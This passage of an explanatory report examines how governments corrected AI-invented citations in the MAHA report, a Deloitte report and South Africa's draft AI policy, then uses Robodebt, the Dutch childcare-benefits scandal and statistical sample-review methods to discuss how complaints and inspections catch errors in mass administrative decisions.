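The passengers' group would need months and a lawyer to sue over the brake rule, but it could write to the department or ring a journalist in an afternoon, without showing standing or waiting for a final action. The result depends on who takes up the complaint. An agency or a minister can withdraw their own document the same day. A legislature can summon officials and change the law. An inspector general, who audits a US agency from within, and an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can usually only recommend a correction.

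### Three documents with invented sources

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the more than 500 studies cited in the MAHA report did not seem to exist. One supposed author confirmed that she had researched anxiety in children but had not written the paper listed, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025).

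The White House replaced all seven invented references in the MAHA report within hours. Five of the replacements were completely different sources, and the other two were real studies by researchers whom the report had credited with the invented ones, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn't Exist*. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and would not comment on whether the health department had used AI. The Washington Post found signs that a chatbot had produced several of the citations, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

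Deloitte's report for the Australian government took longer to correct. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the consulting firm to check the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments and other obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that did not exist, and he alerted the media. Emails released by the department show that it learned of the problem on 22 August, when a journalist asked about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that she never wrote them. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

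Deloitte apologised to the department at once but did not mention AI. The department learned about the AI use from a letter to a different ministry, in which the firm admitted using generative AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case. The department received corrected versions on 26 September, five weeks after the journalist's question, with the same findings and recommendations. It demanded back the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$440,000 according to CFO Dive, and Deloitte repaid it.

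South Africa's government went furthest. On 10 April 2026 it published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Two weeks later the organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft, and the news site News24 reported that at least six of its 67 references were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. "The most plausible explanation is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification," he said in a statement quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

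| Document | Who raised the alarm | Time from alarm to response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report, US | Reporters | Hours | References and a little of the wording |
| Deloitte report, Australia | An academic, through a journalist | Five weeks | References and the summary of a court case |
| Draft AI policy, South Africa | An outside organisation and reporters | Two days | The minister withdrew the entire draft |

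Journalists played a part in all three cases. Malatsi told Parliament his department had noticed nothing wrong until News24's reporting prompted it to check, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Article One's letter arrived so close to the news report that nobody can tell whether the letter alone would have prompted action.

Invented citations are also unusual in a way that helps outsiders expose them. A model often attaches a real scholar's name to a nonexistent work, and a reporter can ask the scholar whether she wrote it. When a housing office's letter overstates a tenant's working hours, no third party can settle the question in one email, and few newspapers would print the story.

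### Footnotes or policy?

The correction to the MAHA report was the fastest and also the poorest. The psychologist Pim Cuijpers told NOTUS that the updated report cited his work to show that psychotherapy helps children more than medication does, although his study covered only adults. Harold Farber, a lung specialist, had a similar complaint. The first version credited him with a nonexistent paper and with an estimate that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. The update cited a real study of his and replaced the estimate with the vaguer phrase "evidence of overprescription". But that study covered only one insurance programme in Texas, and Farber had already warned the reporters against generalising from it.

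By then the White House had changed at least 18 citations and stopped marking its changes. Readers could trace the changes only because the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, had kept the older versions.

Officials defended the report by saying that its substance had not changed. That is a good defence only if the evidence was sound all along and only the references were garbled. A new footnote is weak evidence for the sentence it supports, because someone searching for a source on a topic with hundreds of studies will probably find one that seems to fit, whether or not the sentence is true. Rudge made much the same objection to Deloitte's corrections, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. He argued that replacing each fake reference with several new ones did not show that the original claims had rested on evidence. A US court would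 refuse to uphold a rule on reasons that an agency supplied afterwards, but no such principle applies to a ministry that edits its own report.

Some of Deloitte's errors were substantive. The journalist's query included an article by the law professor Terry Carney that the firm had listed under the wrong title. Deloitte cited it to support a modular design for the computer system, but the article criticised excessive conditions on welfare.

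Withdrawing everything can cause a long delay. South Africa's department first planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but an official has since said that it won't appear before March (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). That is a delay of at least 11 months because of at least six bad references. The policy may have needed the extra work anyway, since Malatsi admitted that the government lacked the expertise to lead AI policy, and he has appointed seven unpaid experts to review the draft and its evidence. A draft is also easy to withdraw because nobody has yet made plans that depend on it.

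Another South African ministry took the opposite course and kept a policy that the cabinet had already approved. The Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* announced that the reference list in a white paper on immigration included entries that AI had apparently invented. The department withdrew only the list, explaining that somebody had added the references afterwards and that the text did not cite them. If so, deleting them could not weaken the argument, but readers had never been able to use the list to trace a particular claim to its source.

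Home Affairs then hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT became public. Neither the White House nor Deloitte announced a similar review. A fire alarm thus led to a police patrol of the department's other work, which was sensible because its staff could easily have repeated the error.

### Legislatures and inspectors general

Members of South Africa's Parliament questioned Malatsi and his officials in May. They learned that two officials, by then suspended, had used ChatGPT without disclosing it while editing the draft, and that the department suspected the references came from a translated document from Chile. The committee doubted that two people could be wholly to blame for a text that had passed several stages of approval, and Malatsi conceded that there was also "a systems challenge".

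Parliament had less success in November, when officials rewriting the policy told the committee they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). A committee can embarrass a minister over an error that is already public, but it needs the department's co-operation to find out whether the next draft is better.

Inspectors general do not depend on volunteers in this way. A 1978 law created these posts in US agencies, and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, summarised research on it. The researcher described inspectors general as active police patrols with far more staff and money than congressional committees, and found that their creation had largely reduced Congress's own investigative work. Inspectors general also take tips from the public, so one office can combine both kinds of oversight. Their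 weakness is that the president can dismiss them at will. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once in January 2025.

### Robodebt

Public embarrassment got quick results with the three documents because a government can easily change a footnote, or even a draft. In two older scandals, where correcting the error meant giving back hundreds of millions, the systems carried on for years while people complained. Neither system used generative AI, but both applied a fixed method to many thousands of people.

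The Australian example is connected to the Deloitte report. Carney, whose article Deloitte misnamed, had been a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. Deloitte, with help from AI, also wrongly summarised *Amato*, the court case that ended the Robodebt scheme.

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The Department of Human Services divided each total evenly across the year and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a sign of overpayment. Take a woman who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives

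13,000 ÷ 26 = 500

dollars for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The department would conclude that she had hidden A$500 a fortnight and send her a debt notice. The scheme reached back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so she might need payslips that were several years old to prove it wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in April 2015 and raised debts based on income averaging alone until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

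Robodebt's victims did complain, and the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. On 8 March 2017, Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why it was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government said that 424 tribunal cases had gone against income averaging. The Canberra Times reports 431 that went against it and 114 that accepted it, which would mean that the government lost about four in five rulings on the point.

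The department applied each ruling only to the case it decided. It did not appeal Carney's decisions, or the similar ones that followed, to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions are public, unlike those at the first tier. A royal commission, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". It also found, according to the Canberra Times, that the lack of appeals shielded the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, from bad publicity. A person who received a debt notice in 2018 therefore had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method behind it.

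The rulings did reach the department's appeals branch. Its manager told the commission that she had not read the key decision or the 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Even if most of the staff had other work, ten people could have read them all if each read five or six every working day.

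The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, and in April 2017, a month after Carney's first decision, it published a report recommending improvements to how the scheme treated people. The scheme continued after the report. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the royal commission later criticised the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner. An ombudsman who suggests clearer letters but leaves the legal question open can do some harm, because officials may then say that a watchdog has reviewed the scheme.

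The government gave up two years and eight months after Carney's first decision, and only once *Amato* had reached the Federal Court, where a loss would be public and apply well beyond one person. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government agreed that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before then. It accepted all 56 recommendations it addressed, some only in principle. Several of the commission's proposals would make it harder for officials to ignore tribunal decisions. Holding individuals accountable has taken longer. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission was still dealing with people the royal commission had referred to it (*Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, 2026).

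### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Dutch parents who appealed had a different problem, because the country's highest administrative court agreed with the officials.

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. Suppose a family received €10,000 for the year, had to pay the nursery €1,000 of its own money, and could prove paying only €800. The tax office would often demand all €10,000 back. It also accused many families of fraud over missing signatures or small mistakes on forms. From 2013, a self-learning computer model helped choose which applications officials would examine. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), criticised the model for treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

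Parents first had to object to the tax office, which had made the decision. If they then went to court, the Council of State, which has the final say in such cases, held for years, until October 2019, that the law required repayment of the full amount. Judged by its record in court, the tax office would have seemed to be doing well. A low success rate on appeal can mean that the decisions are right, or that the appeals body is making the same mistake as the office.

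In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised her superiors that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but they did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose allowance the tax office had stopped, and also recommended compensation. He had no power to order it, and more than two years passed before the first payments.

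A few members of parliament and journalists eventually exposed the matter through persistent work. The Dutch parliament's committee of inquiry concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament for writing a law that left so little room for leniency, and the administrative courts for applying it so strictly. The government resigned in January 2021.

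### Why winning complaints did not stop the schemes

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a complaint could fully succeed for the person who made it without changing the method behind the decision. Invented figures, close to the scheme's average of about A$2,000 per person, show why this can suit a department.

Suppose it sends out 100,000 debt notices for A$2,000 each, all using the same unlawful method. One per cent of the recipients appeal to a tribunal, and 80% of them win. The department cancels 800 debts, worth A$1.6 million, and keeps the other A$198.4 million. Now suppose it considers challenging one of these rulings in a higher court. Victory would let it enforce the 800 debts as well. Defeat would oblige it to cancel all the rest. If p is the chance of defeat, an appeal makes financial sense only when

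p × 198.4 < (1 − p) × 1.6,

which means that p must be below 0.8%. A department that cares only about money will accept hundreds of defeats in private before it risks one in public, even if it is fairly sure that it is right.

Real officials also care about other things, including the law and their reputations. But judging by this calculation, a department's willingness to settle shouldn't reassure anybody, because an agency that quickly gives in to every complainant may be either generous or protecting the method from a ruling that would cover everyone.

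The same thing could happen at a housing office whose model leaves the exception for carers out of 1,000 letters. If 20 carers complain and the office corrects their letters, its records will show every complaint resolved, but 980 families will still have the wrong award. Finding those families should be easier than finding Robodebt's victims was, because the office can search its letters for the missing exception. But it will only search if clerks record why they upheld each complaint and someone outside the unit that drafted the letters reads those reasons together.

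### When chatbots write the complaints

Robodebt's victims complained in large numbers without chatbots, but people who receive a wrong decision today can use AI to help write their complaints. In the United States, the software engineer Holden Karau built Fight Health Insurance, a free website that uses AI to draft appeals against insurers' refusals. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that uses AI to look for grounds to oppose a planning application and writes the objection for £45. A competent draft could help someone who is ill, or who struggles with official English, to appeal rather than give up.

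It is less clear how much chatbots have added to responders' workloads. New appeals to British social security tribunals rose by 55%. Chatbots may have contributed, but so may changes in benefit rules or in the number of refusals, and the number of appeals alone cannot separate these causes.

The quality of AI-written complaints is mixed. A planning lawyer told the Guardian that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing appeal decisions that did not exist, and American courts have found the same fault in hundreds of cases involving people without lawyers. But a carer whose chatbot made up a tribunal ruling may still be right about the exception, and a responder who rejects her letter because of the citation could miss a real error. Checking the letter properly takes longer, though, and keeps other people waiting.

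As with the appeals body in the caseload of 10,000 decisions, extra false alarms crowd out valid complaints if the number of staff stays the same. Suppose an ombudsman's office can examine 1,000 complaints a year and receives 300 valid ones and 700 false alarms. Chatbots then double the valid complaints to 600 and quadruple the false alarms to 2,800. If the office picks 1,000 of the 3,400 at random, each complaint has a 29% chance of being examined, and the office will examine about 176 valid ones, down from 300. If it takes complaints in order of arrival, the queue grows by 2,400 in the first year, and someone who complains at the end of that year will wait nearly two and a half years.

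Once an office is at capacity, the number of valid complaints it examines depends on the share of complaints that are valid, regardless of how many it receives. In this example, that share fell from 30% to 18%. If chatbots had quadrupled both valid and invalid complaints, the office would still have examined 300 valid ones but left another 900 unexamined.

Quick sorting could more than make up the loss. Suppose a full examination takes five hours, and a clerk needs ten minutes to check whether a complaint identifies a specific error and includes proof. Sorting all 3,400 complaints takes 567 hours, as long as about 113 examinations, which leaves time for 887. If the clerk keeps 90% of the valid complaints and 20% of the false alarms, 1,100 remain. The office can examine 81% of those, including about 435 valid ones. That is more valid complaints than it examined before anyone used a chatbot,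 because more people with valid complaints now file them.

The 60 valid complaints that the clerk discards are unlikely to be a random selection. The clerk will let through a tenant who has payslips, but probably not someone who senses that her letter left something out and can't say what. An office that sorts complaints with a language model also has to watch for complaints that only sound specific, since anyone can use a chatbot to produce a precise-looking claim.

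Many complaints may also share one cause. If 400 carers object to the same missing exception, the ombudsman can investigate it once, in perhaps 20 hours, instead of spending 2,000 hours examining each complaint separately. Chatbots make such groups harder to spot by wording each letter differently, so staff would have to sort complaints by the rule in dispute instead of by similar text. Sorting them this way would show the office that the method was faulty, which the officials who settled Robodebt appeals one by one had strong reasons to avoid finding out.

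## What does random-sample review find?

Random-sample review means picking decisions at random and checking them. An office needs it because, however well it sorts complaints, it learns nothing from people who don't complain, such as a carer who never wrote in or a tenant who kept quiet about an overpayment. Their decision letters are as likely to be picked as anyone else's, so the results describe the whole caseload.

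### How a sample review works

Suppose the housing office wants to know how often its AI-drafted letters are wrong. It first defines the caseload, say all 10,000 decisions on rent support in one year. If the list covers only people who receive money, the review can't find wrong refusals. A computer then draws 400 case numbers at random. Managers must not replace a file because it is missing or awkward, since those files may have more errors than the rest.

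A reviewer decides each case afresh from the evidence and the law, ideally before she reads the letter, because reading it first may lead her to ask only whether it is defensible. She records the size and direction of each error and never lets one cancel another. If a tenant gets $50 too much and a widow gets $50 too little, the average error is zero, but both decisions are wrong. The office then corrects the wrong decisions and tells the people responsible for the drafts what went wrong.

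*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) draws practical advice from US agencies that use random-sample review. Reviewers from inside the office know the work better than outsiders do, but they have a conflict of interest. Checking a draft before it goes out prevents harm, whereas feedback that comes months later is easy to ignore. The paper also advises giving feedback to support staff who write first drafts, because a judge may dismiss criticism of text that somebody else wrote. When a language model writes the draft, feedback should also reach whoever writes the model's instructions.

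### How precise is the estimate?

If the reviewer finds 20 errors in the 400 files, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%. Another 400 files would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual margin, which covers the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100, is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 2.9% and 7.1%, which means between 290 and 710 wrong decisions. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

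The size of the caseload hardly affects the margin of error. If AI drafting raised the office's output to 100,000 letters, a sample of 400 files would still estimate the error rate about as precisely, but an appeals body with the same staff would correct a smaller share of the errors.

A sample corrects few errors directly. If the invented caseload contains 500 errors, the review fixes about 20, or 4%, compared with the 2% that complaints fixed. About ten of the 20 would be favourable errors, which complaints never reach. ACUS's *Recommendation 2021-10* (2021), official advice to US agencies, treats correcting individual cases as a secondary purpose of such reviews.

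Patterns are more valuable. Suppose eight of the 20 errors involve the missing exception for carers. That suggests about 200 letters in the whole caseload have the same error, and the office can search for the rest. A model that follows the same instructions for every letter is likely to repeat its mistakes, which makes them easier to find by sampling. If a mistake affects 1% of the letters, a sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

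### Errors too rare for a simple sample

A clean sample is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the reviewer checks 300 files and finds no errors. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or about 5%. So the office can't confidently rule out an error rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 wrong decisions. (A handy approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of files.)

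Suppose that five of the 10,000 letters wrongly end tenants' support, and that those tenants may lose their homes. A simple random sample of 400 letters has an 82% chance of missing all five. The office can lower that chance by splitting the caseload into groups, or strata, and sampling more heavily from the one where errors do the most harm. If 500 letters ended somebody's support, the reviewer could read 250 of those and 150 of the other 9,500. She would still read 400 letters, but her chance of missing all five errors would fall to about 3%.

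The office then has to weight the results. Suppose the reviewer finds 25 errors among the 250 riskier letters and 7 among the other 150. Adding them gives 32 in 400, or 8%, which is too high because she read a much larger share of the riskier letters. The first group's rate implies 50 errors in all 500 riskier letters, and the second group's implies about 443 in the other 9,500. The total is about 493 in 10,000, or 4.9%.

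The choice of whom to review can put pressure on officials. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration's "Bellmon Review" initially targeted judges who were especially likely to approve disability claims. A judge could reasonably conclude that approving fewer claims would help avoid review. Lawsuits and political opposition ended the programme. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, the agency's Appeals Council now selects some cases at random and others by their issues and facts, but not by who decided them.

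### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

Measuring errors doesn't guarantee that anyone will reduce them. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 15 years of reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over US veterans' benefits. The Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for a team of full-time lawyers to check. If the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so that she could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

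Because the lawyers read a random sample of drafts, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other respects. If the reviews worked, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court above the Board should have overturned or sent back fewer of them. Ho and colleagues examined records of nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable difference in either outcome.

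The reviewers' standard was very lenient. The Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that when veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all the approved decisions, but it does show that the reviewers often approved work in which the court found serious faults.

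Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the reviews probably failed by design. The Board used the same programme to correct errors and to produce its accuracy score, so every error the reviewers recorded made the Board look worse. David Ames, who had run the review office and helped write the study, told SIEPR that his lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argued that the Board used the programme to placate Congress.

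Judges may have been more careful because any of their drafts might be reviewed. This would have improved the reviewed and unreviewed cases alike, so the experiment's comparison of the two groups would not have revealed the benefit.

The Board still reviews drafts, and *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony by a director at the congressional auditor GAO, examines the process. In fiscal 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts (8.1%) under the newer of the Board's two appeals procedures. GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions might have contained errors, though judges may have fixed some before sending them out. Nobody knows how many they fixed, because judges may ignore the memos and the Board doesn't track what they do. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

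These figures are probably too low, since the reviewers count only errors that the Board calls "undebatable", and most of the team must agree on each one. Meanwhile the court returned about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, mostly because the Board had not explained its findings adequately.

The Board replied that such returns often come from agreements between the two sides' lawyers, who may simply differ on whether an explanation is good enough, and that the court completely reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. This is a fair objection to treating every returned case as a wrongly refused benefit. But it also suggests a problem with reviewing AI drafts, because a language model could easily supply the missing explanations. The Board's results in court might then improve even if just as many veterans were wrongly refused, and a reviewer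 would have to decide the cases again to find out.

Ho, Marcus and Ray also mention that, in the Board's data, errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases together. This suggests that decisions nobody appeals can contain many errors. It doesn't show that veterans appeal without regard to whether the Board made a mistake. More than 92% of the Board's decisions never reach the court, according to the Board's reply to GAO, so the two rates would be close whatever the error rate in appealed cases.

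### Social Security's use of reviews

The Social Security Administration seems to have benefited more from its reviews. By the early 2000s, it had learned that courts and appeals bodies kept returning cases for much the same reasons, and that these returns had done little to change how its judges decided. When it looked for patterns across many decisions, it found that some persistent errors came from ambiguous policy. It then clarified the policy, which correcting each judge separately would not have done.

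Comparing judges can also expose problems that no claimant could see. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that one judge approved 89% of disability claims, while a colleague in the same hearing office with the same kind of claimants approved 19%. A supervisor can use this gap to decide where to look, though it doesn't show which judge was wrong, and some variation is unavoidable when cases depend on judgement.

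The evidence for Social Security's success is weaker than the evidence for the Board's failure. Ray was a senior official in the agency's appeals operation, and the report doesn't describe a randomised comparison like the one at the Board. Still, Social Security used its findings to change its instructions. A housing office can do the same if its reviewers find that a model keeps misreading an unclear rule.

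### Food stamps and the pull of a target

The largest benefit-accuracy programme in these examples checks SNAP, the US food-stamp programme. States randomly select about 50,000 cases a year for review, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews roughly half of them again (USDA, 2023). If USDA finds an error in a state's review, it changes the result or sends the case back. States must also repay households they underpaid and recover overpayments, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*.

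USDA (2026) announced a national payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal 2025. That total adds together underpayments and overpayments, and complaints rarely expose the overpayments.

Some of these errors were not the original caseworker's fault. *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, from APHSA, an association of state welfare agencies, notes that reviewers may work months later, with information the caseworker never had. An office that wants to judge its language model should therefore record separately whether the payment was right and whether the draft was right on the evidence in the file when it was written.

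The rate also leaves out small errors. In fiscal 2025 a household's error counted only if it exceeded $57, while USDA lists a threshold of $5 for the years up to 1999. A mistake that cost a family $50 a month would have counted under the earlier threshold but not in fiscal 2025, so the official rates from the two periods are not directly comparable.

The error rate will soon have much larger consequences. Under a new law, states with rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. A state that distributes $2 billion a year would owe $100 million at a rate of 6% but nothing at 5.9%. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that Congress set up the reviews in 1977 to diagnose problems rather than punish states.

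A sample is a poor basis for such a sharp cut-off. With 50,000 reviews a year nationwide, the average state has about 1,000. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a measured rate of 6% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The real rate is a share of money, so its margin will differ. A state could owe $100 million because of which households happened to be in its sample. For the first year, states may choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. This protects them from one unlucky sample, but it also lets them use a rate that is low only by chance.

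The target also doesn't cover wrongly refusing or ending benefits. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) notes that states face no penalty for these mistakes. For example, a caseworker might have an applicant whose working hours change every week. Approving the claim may count against the state if she gets the income wrong by enough, but refusing it because a document is missing doesn't affect the payment error rate, even if the family was entitled to help. Complaints would push her towards approving the claim only if wrongly refused families usually appealed.

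A fairer target is possible, because states already sample refused and terminated cases too. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2022* describes a separate error rate for them. Errors in this group may be very common. A paper on a Colorado trial of AI in unemployment benefits cites a figure of 44% for incorrect SNAP denials. If that figure comes from these reviews, it may include procedural errors, such as a faulty notice, in cases where the refusal itself was right. Even so, it is hard to defend a system that fines states for overpaying a family by $60 a month but not for wrongly giving it no benefits.

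### Reviews of AI-assisted casework

The Home Office's pilots of AI tools in asylum cases included a review of finished decisions, which found similar quality with and without the tools. In the pilot of interview summaries, reviewers checked a "dip-sample" of both kinds of decision, but the Home Office did not report the sample's size or how it was chosen. Officials had logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without.

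Even if reviewers had checked all 429, they could have missed a substantial effect. Suppose 10% of decisions had faults in both groups. The margin on the difference between the groups would be

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 334 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 95) = 0.068,

or almost 7 points. A tool that raised the share of faulty decisions from 10% to 15% could easily have passed. The reviewers did not attribute any of the faults they found to the tool, which is somewhat reassuring. But if they judged a decision without going back to the interview transcript, they would have had no way of noticing that the summary had left something out.

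The other tool finds and summarises information about asylum seekers' home countries, and saved officials an average of 37 minutes per case. Its pilot logged 270 cases with the tool and 214 without. The Home Office again reported similar quality from a sample of unstated size, and recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after any wider introduction. That is good advice, especially since the tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers, according to Open Rights Group.

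The Colorado trial was better designed. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that drafted follow-up questions for unemployment claimants who had quit their jobs, and for their former employers. Eight staff members worked through real past claims, using the model in alternate weeks. Six people, mostly from the state's quality-review team, then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

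The reviewers found no clear difference in quality between questionnaires that the same staff had written with and without the tool. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which could have been chance. However, all eight staff members found the tool useful, and the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the state had originally sent in 54% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 31%.

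Staff who worked without the tool during the trial also beat the old questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. They were not rushing to clear a backlog, they may have been better than average, and they knew somebody was studying their work. An agency that compared the AI drafts only with its old files would have credited the software with an improvement that staff achieved without it.

The trial leaves open whether AI drafting can be useful. Magesh and colleagues used a version of Llama-3 8B, a small model that could run inside the state's secure system, and much stronger models now exist. Two staff members who said the tool often suggested new topics wrote better questionnaires with it, though two people are too few to generalise from. The reviewers judged questions rather than final decisions, so the trial didn't measure whether more claimants got the right decision.

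### When reviewers miss errors

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and a sample of 400 decisions contains 20 errors. A reviewer catches 60% of them, or 12, and wrongly marks 1% of the 380 correct decisions, or about 4. She reports 16 errors, a rate of 4%. That is close to the true rate, but a quarter of the decisions she marked as errors were correct, and she approved eight bad ones.

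If the office knows how often she is wrong, it can correct the estimate. Let s be the share of real errors she catches and f the share of correct decisions she wrongly marks. Then

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

Here the reported rate is 3.95% before rounding, and (0.0395 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01) gives 5%. To estimate s and f, the office could mix in some files that an expert panel has already decided, without telling the reviewer which ones they are. The correction fixes the estimate, but it doesn't help the eight people whose cases contained errors the reviewer missed.

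Persuasive drafts probably lower s. The Los Angeles caseworkers who saw a chatbot's wrong suggestions often gave wrong answers where they would otherwise have been right, and a reviewer who reads a fluent letter first may be misled in the same way. Writing down her own decision before she opens the letter would help protect her. This takes longer, but a review that only checks whether the letter sounds reasonable could take hundreds of hours and find very little.

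An office that improves its reviews should expect its reported error rate to rise. If the reviewer in this example caught 90% of the errors instead of 60%, the rate would go from about 4% to 5.5%, even though the letters were no worse. A manager whose bonus depends on the rate would have a reason to keep the weaker review. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend that agencies publish the exact standard their reviewers use, keep it equally strict over time, and have reviewers check each other's work. They also suggest comparing review results with the outcomes of later appeals, which is how the Board's lenient standard was exposed.

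### Rules can't be sampled like letters

The housing office makes 10,000 similar decisions, but the Transportation Department would issue its rule on brake inspections only once. An error in that rule would affect every bus it covers, and a low error rate among the department's other rules would do little to protect the passengers.

A reviewer could sample the statements inside the preamble. Suppose the preamble cites 300 sources, including one invented study. A random sample of 30 has only a 10% chance of including that study, so checking every citation with software makes more sense. Sampling would work better for estimating how many of the preamble's factual claims have support. But a wrong date and a wrong crash estimate would each count as one error, and sampling would miss an alternative the department never considered, because it would not be on the list of claims.

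Samples of whole rules are small, so they give imprecise estimates. If experts redid the analysis behind ten randomly chosen rules and found serious errors in two, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all the department's rules with serious errors would run from about 3% to 56%. That result could justify a closer look at how the department drafts its rules, but it is nearly useless for measuring whether AI has made them better or worse.

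Ho, Marcus and Ray see strong reasons to review every decision when an agency has few enough cases and enough staff to do so. They wrote about individual cases, but the argument is stronger for major rules, which are fewer and affect more people. Before anyone signs the preamble to the brake rule, an independent team could work out the rule's effect on crashes from the original data, without seeing the department's answer.

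## How can complaints and inspections be combined?

An office can compare a sample of its decisions with its register of complaints to see how many errors nobody reports, which it cannot learn from either source alone.

### Measuring complaint coverage

Take the invented caseload of 10,000 decisions again. The office got 500 wrong, and 20 of those drew a complaint, but nobody there knows the first figure. A reviewer decides 2,000 randomly chosen cases afresh and finds 100 errors. A clerk looks up those 100 cases in the complaints register, and four of them are there. The estimated complaint coverage is

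4 ÷ 100 = 4%.

The estimate is rough because it rests on four cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10%. It is still precise enough to refute a manager's belief that people report most mistakes.

A sample of 400 is big enough to estimate a rough error rate but too small to estimate coverage, the share of errors that draw a complaint. It would contain about 20 errors, and if coverage is 4%, there is a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) that none of them drew a complaint. In that case, the office could conclude only that coverage was probably below 17%.

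Reading 2,000 files at an hour each would take one reviewer a year. She can read fewer by starting with the 115 decisions that the office already knows drew complaints. She should decide all of these afresh to find the 20 real errors among them, rather than rely on the appeals body, which upheld only half of the valid complaints. She then samples 400 of the other 9,885 decisions to estimate how many errors drew no complaint. She should find about 19, which puts coverage between roughly 3% and 7%. This estimate is better and takes about a quarter of the reading. Both methods need a complete register of complaints, including those sent to an ombudsman or a city councillor instead of the office.

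The office can also use complaints to test its inspections. It can add the files behind its ten successful complaints to the reviewer's pile without telling her. If she finds no error in four of them, she is probably missing many other errors too, and likely at a higher rate, since a member of the public managed to spot these ones.

### Letting complaints choose what to inspect

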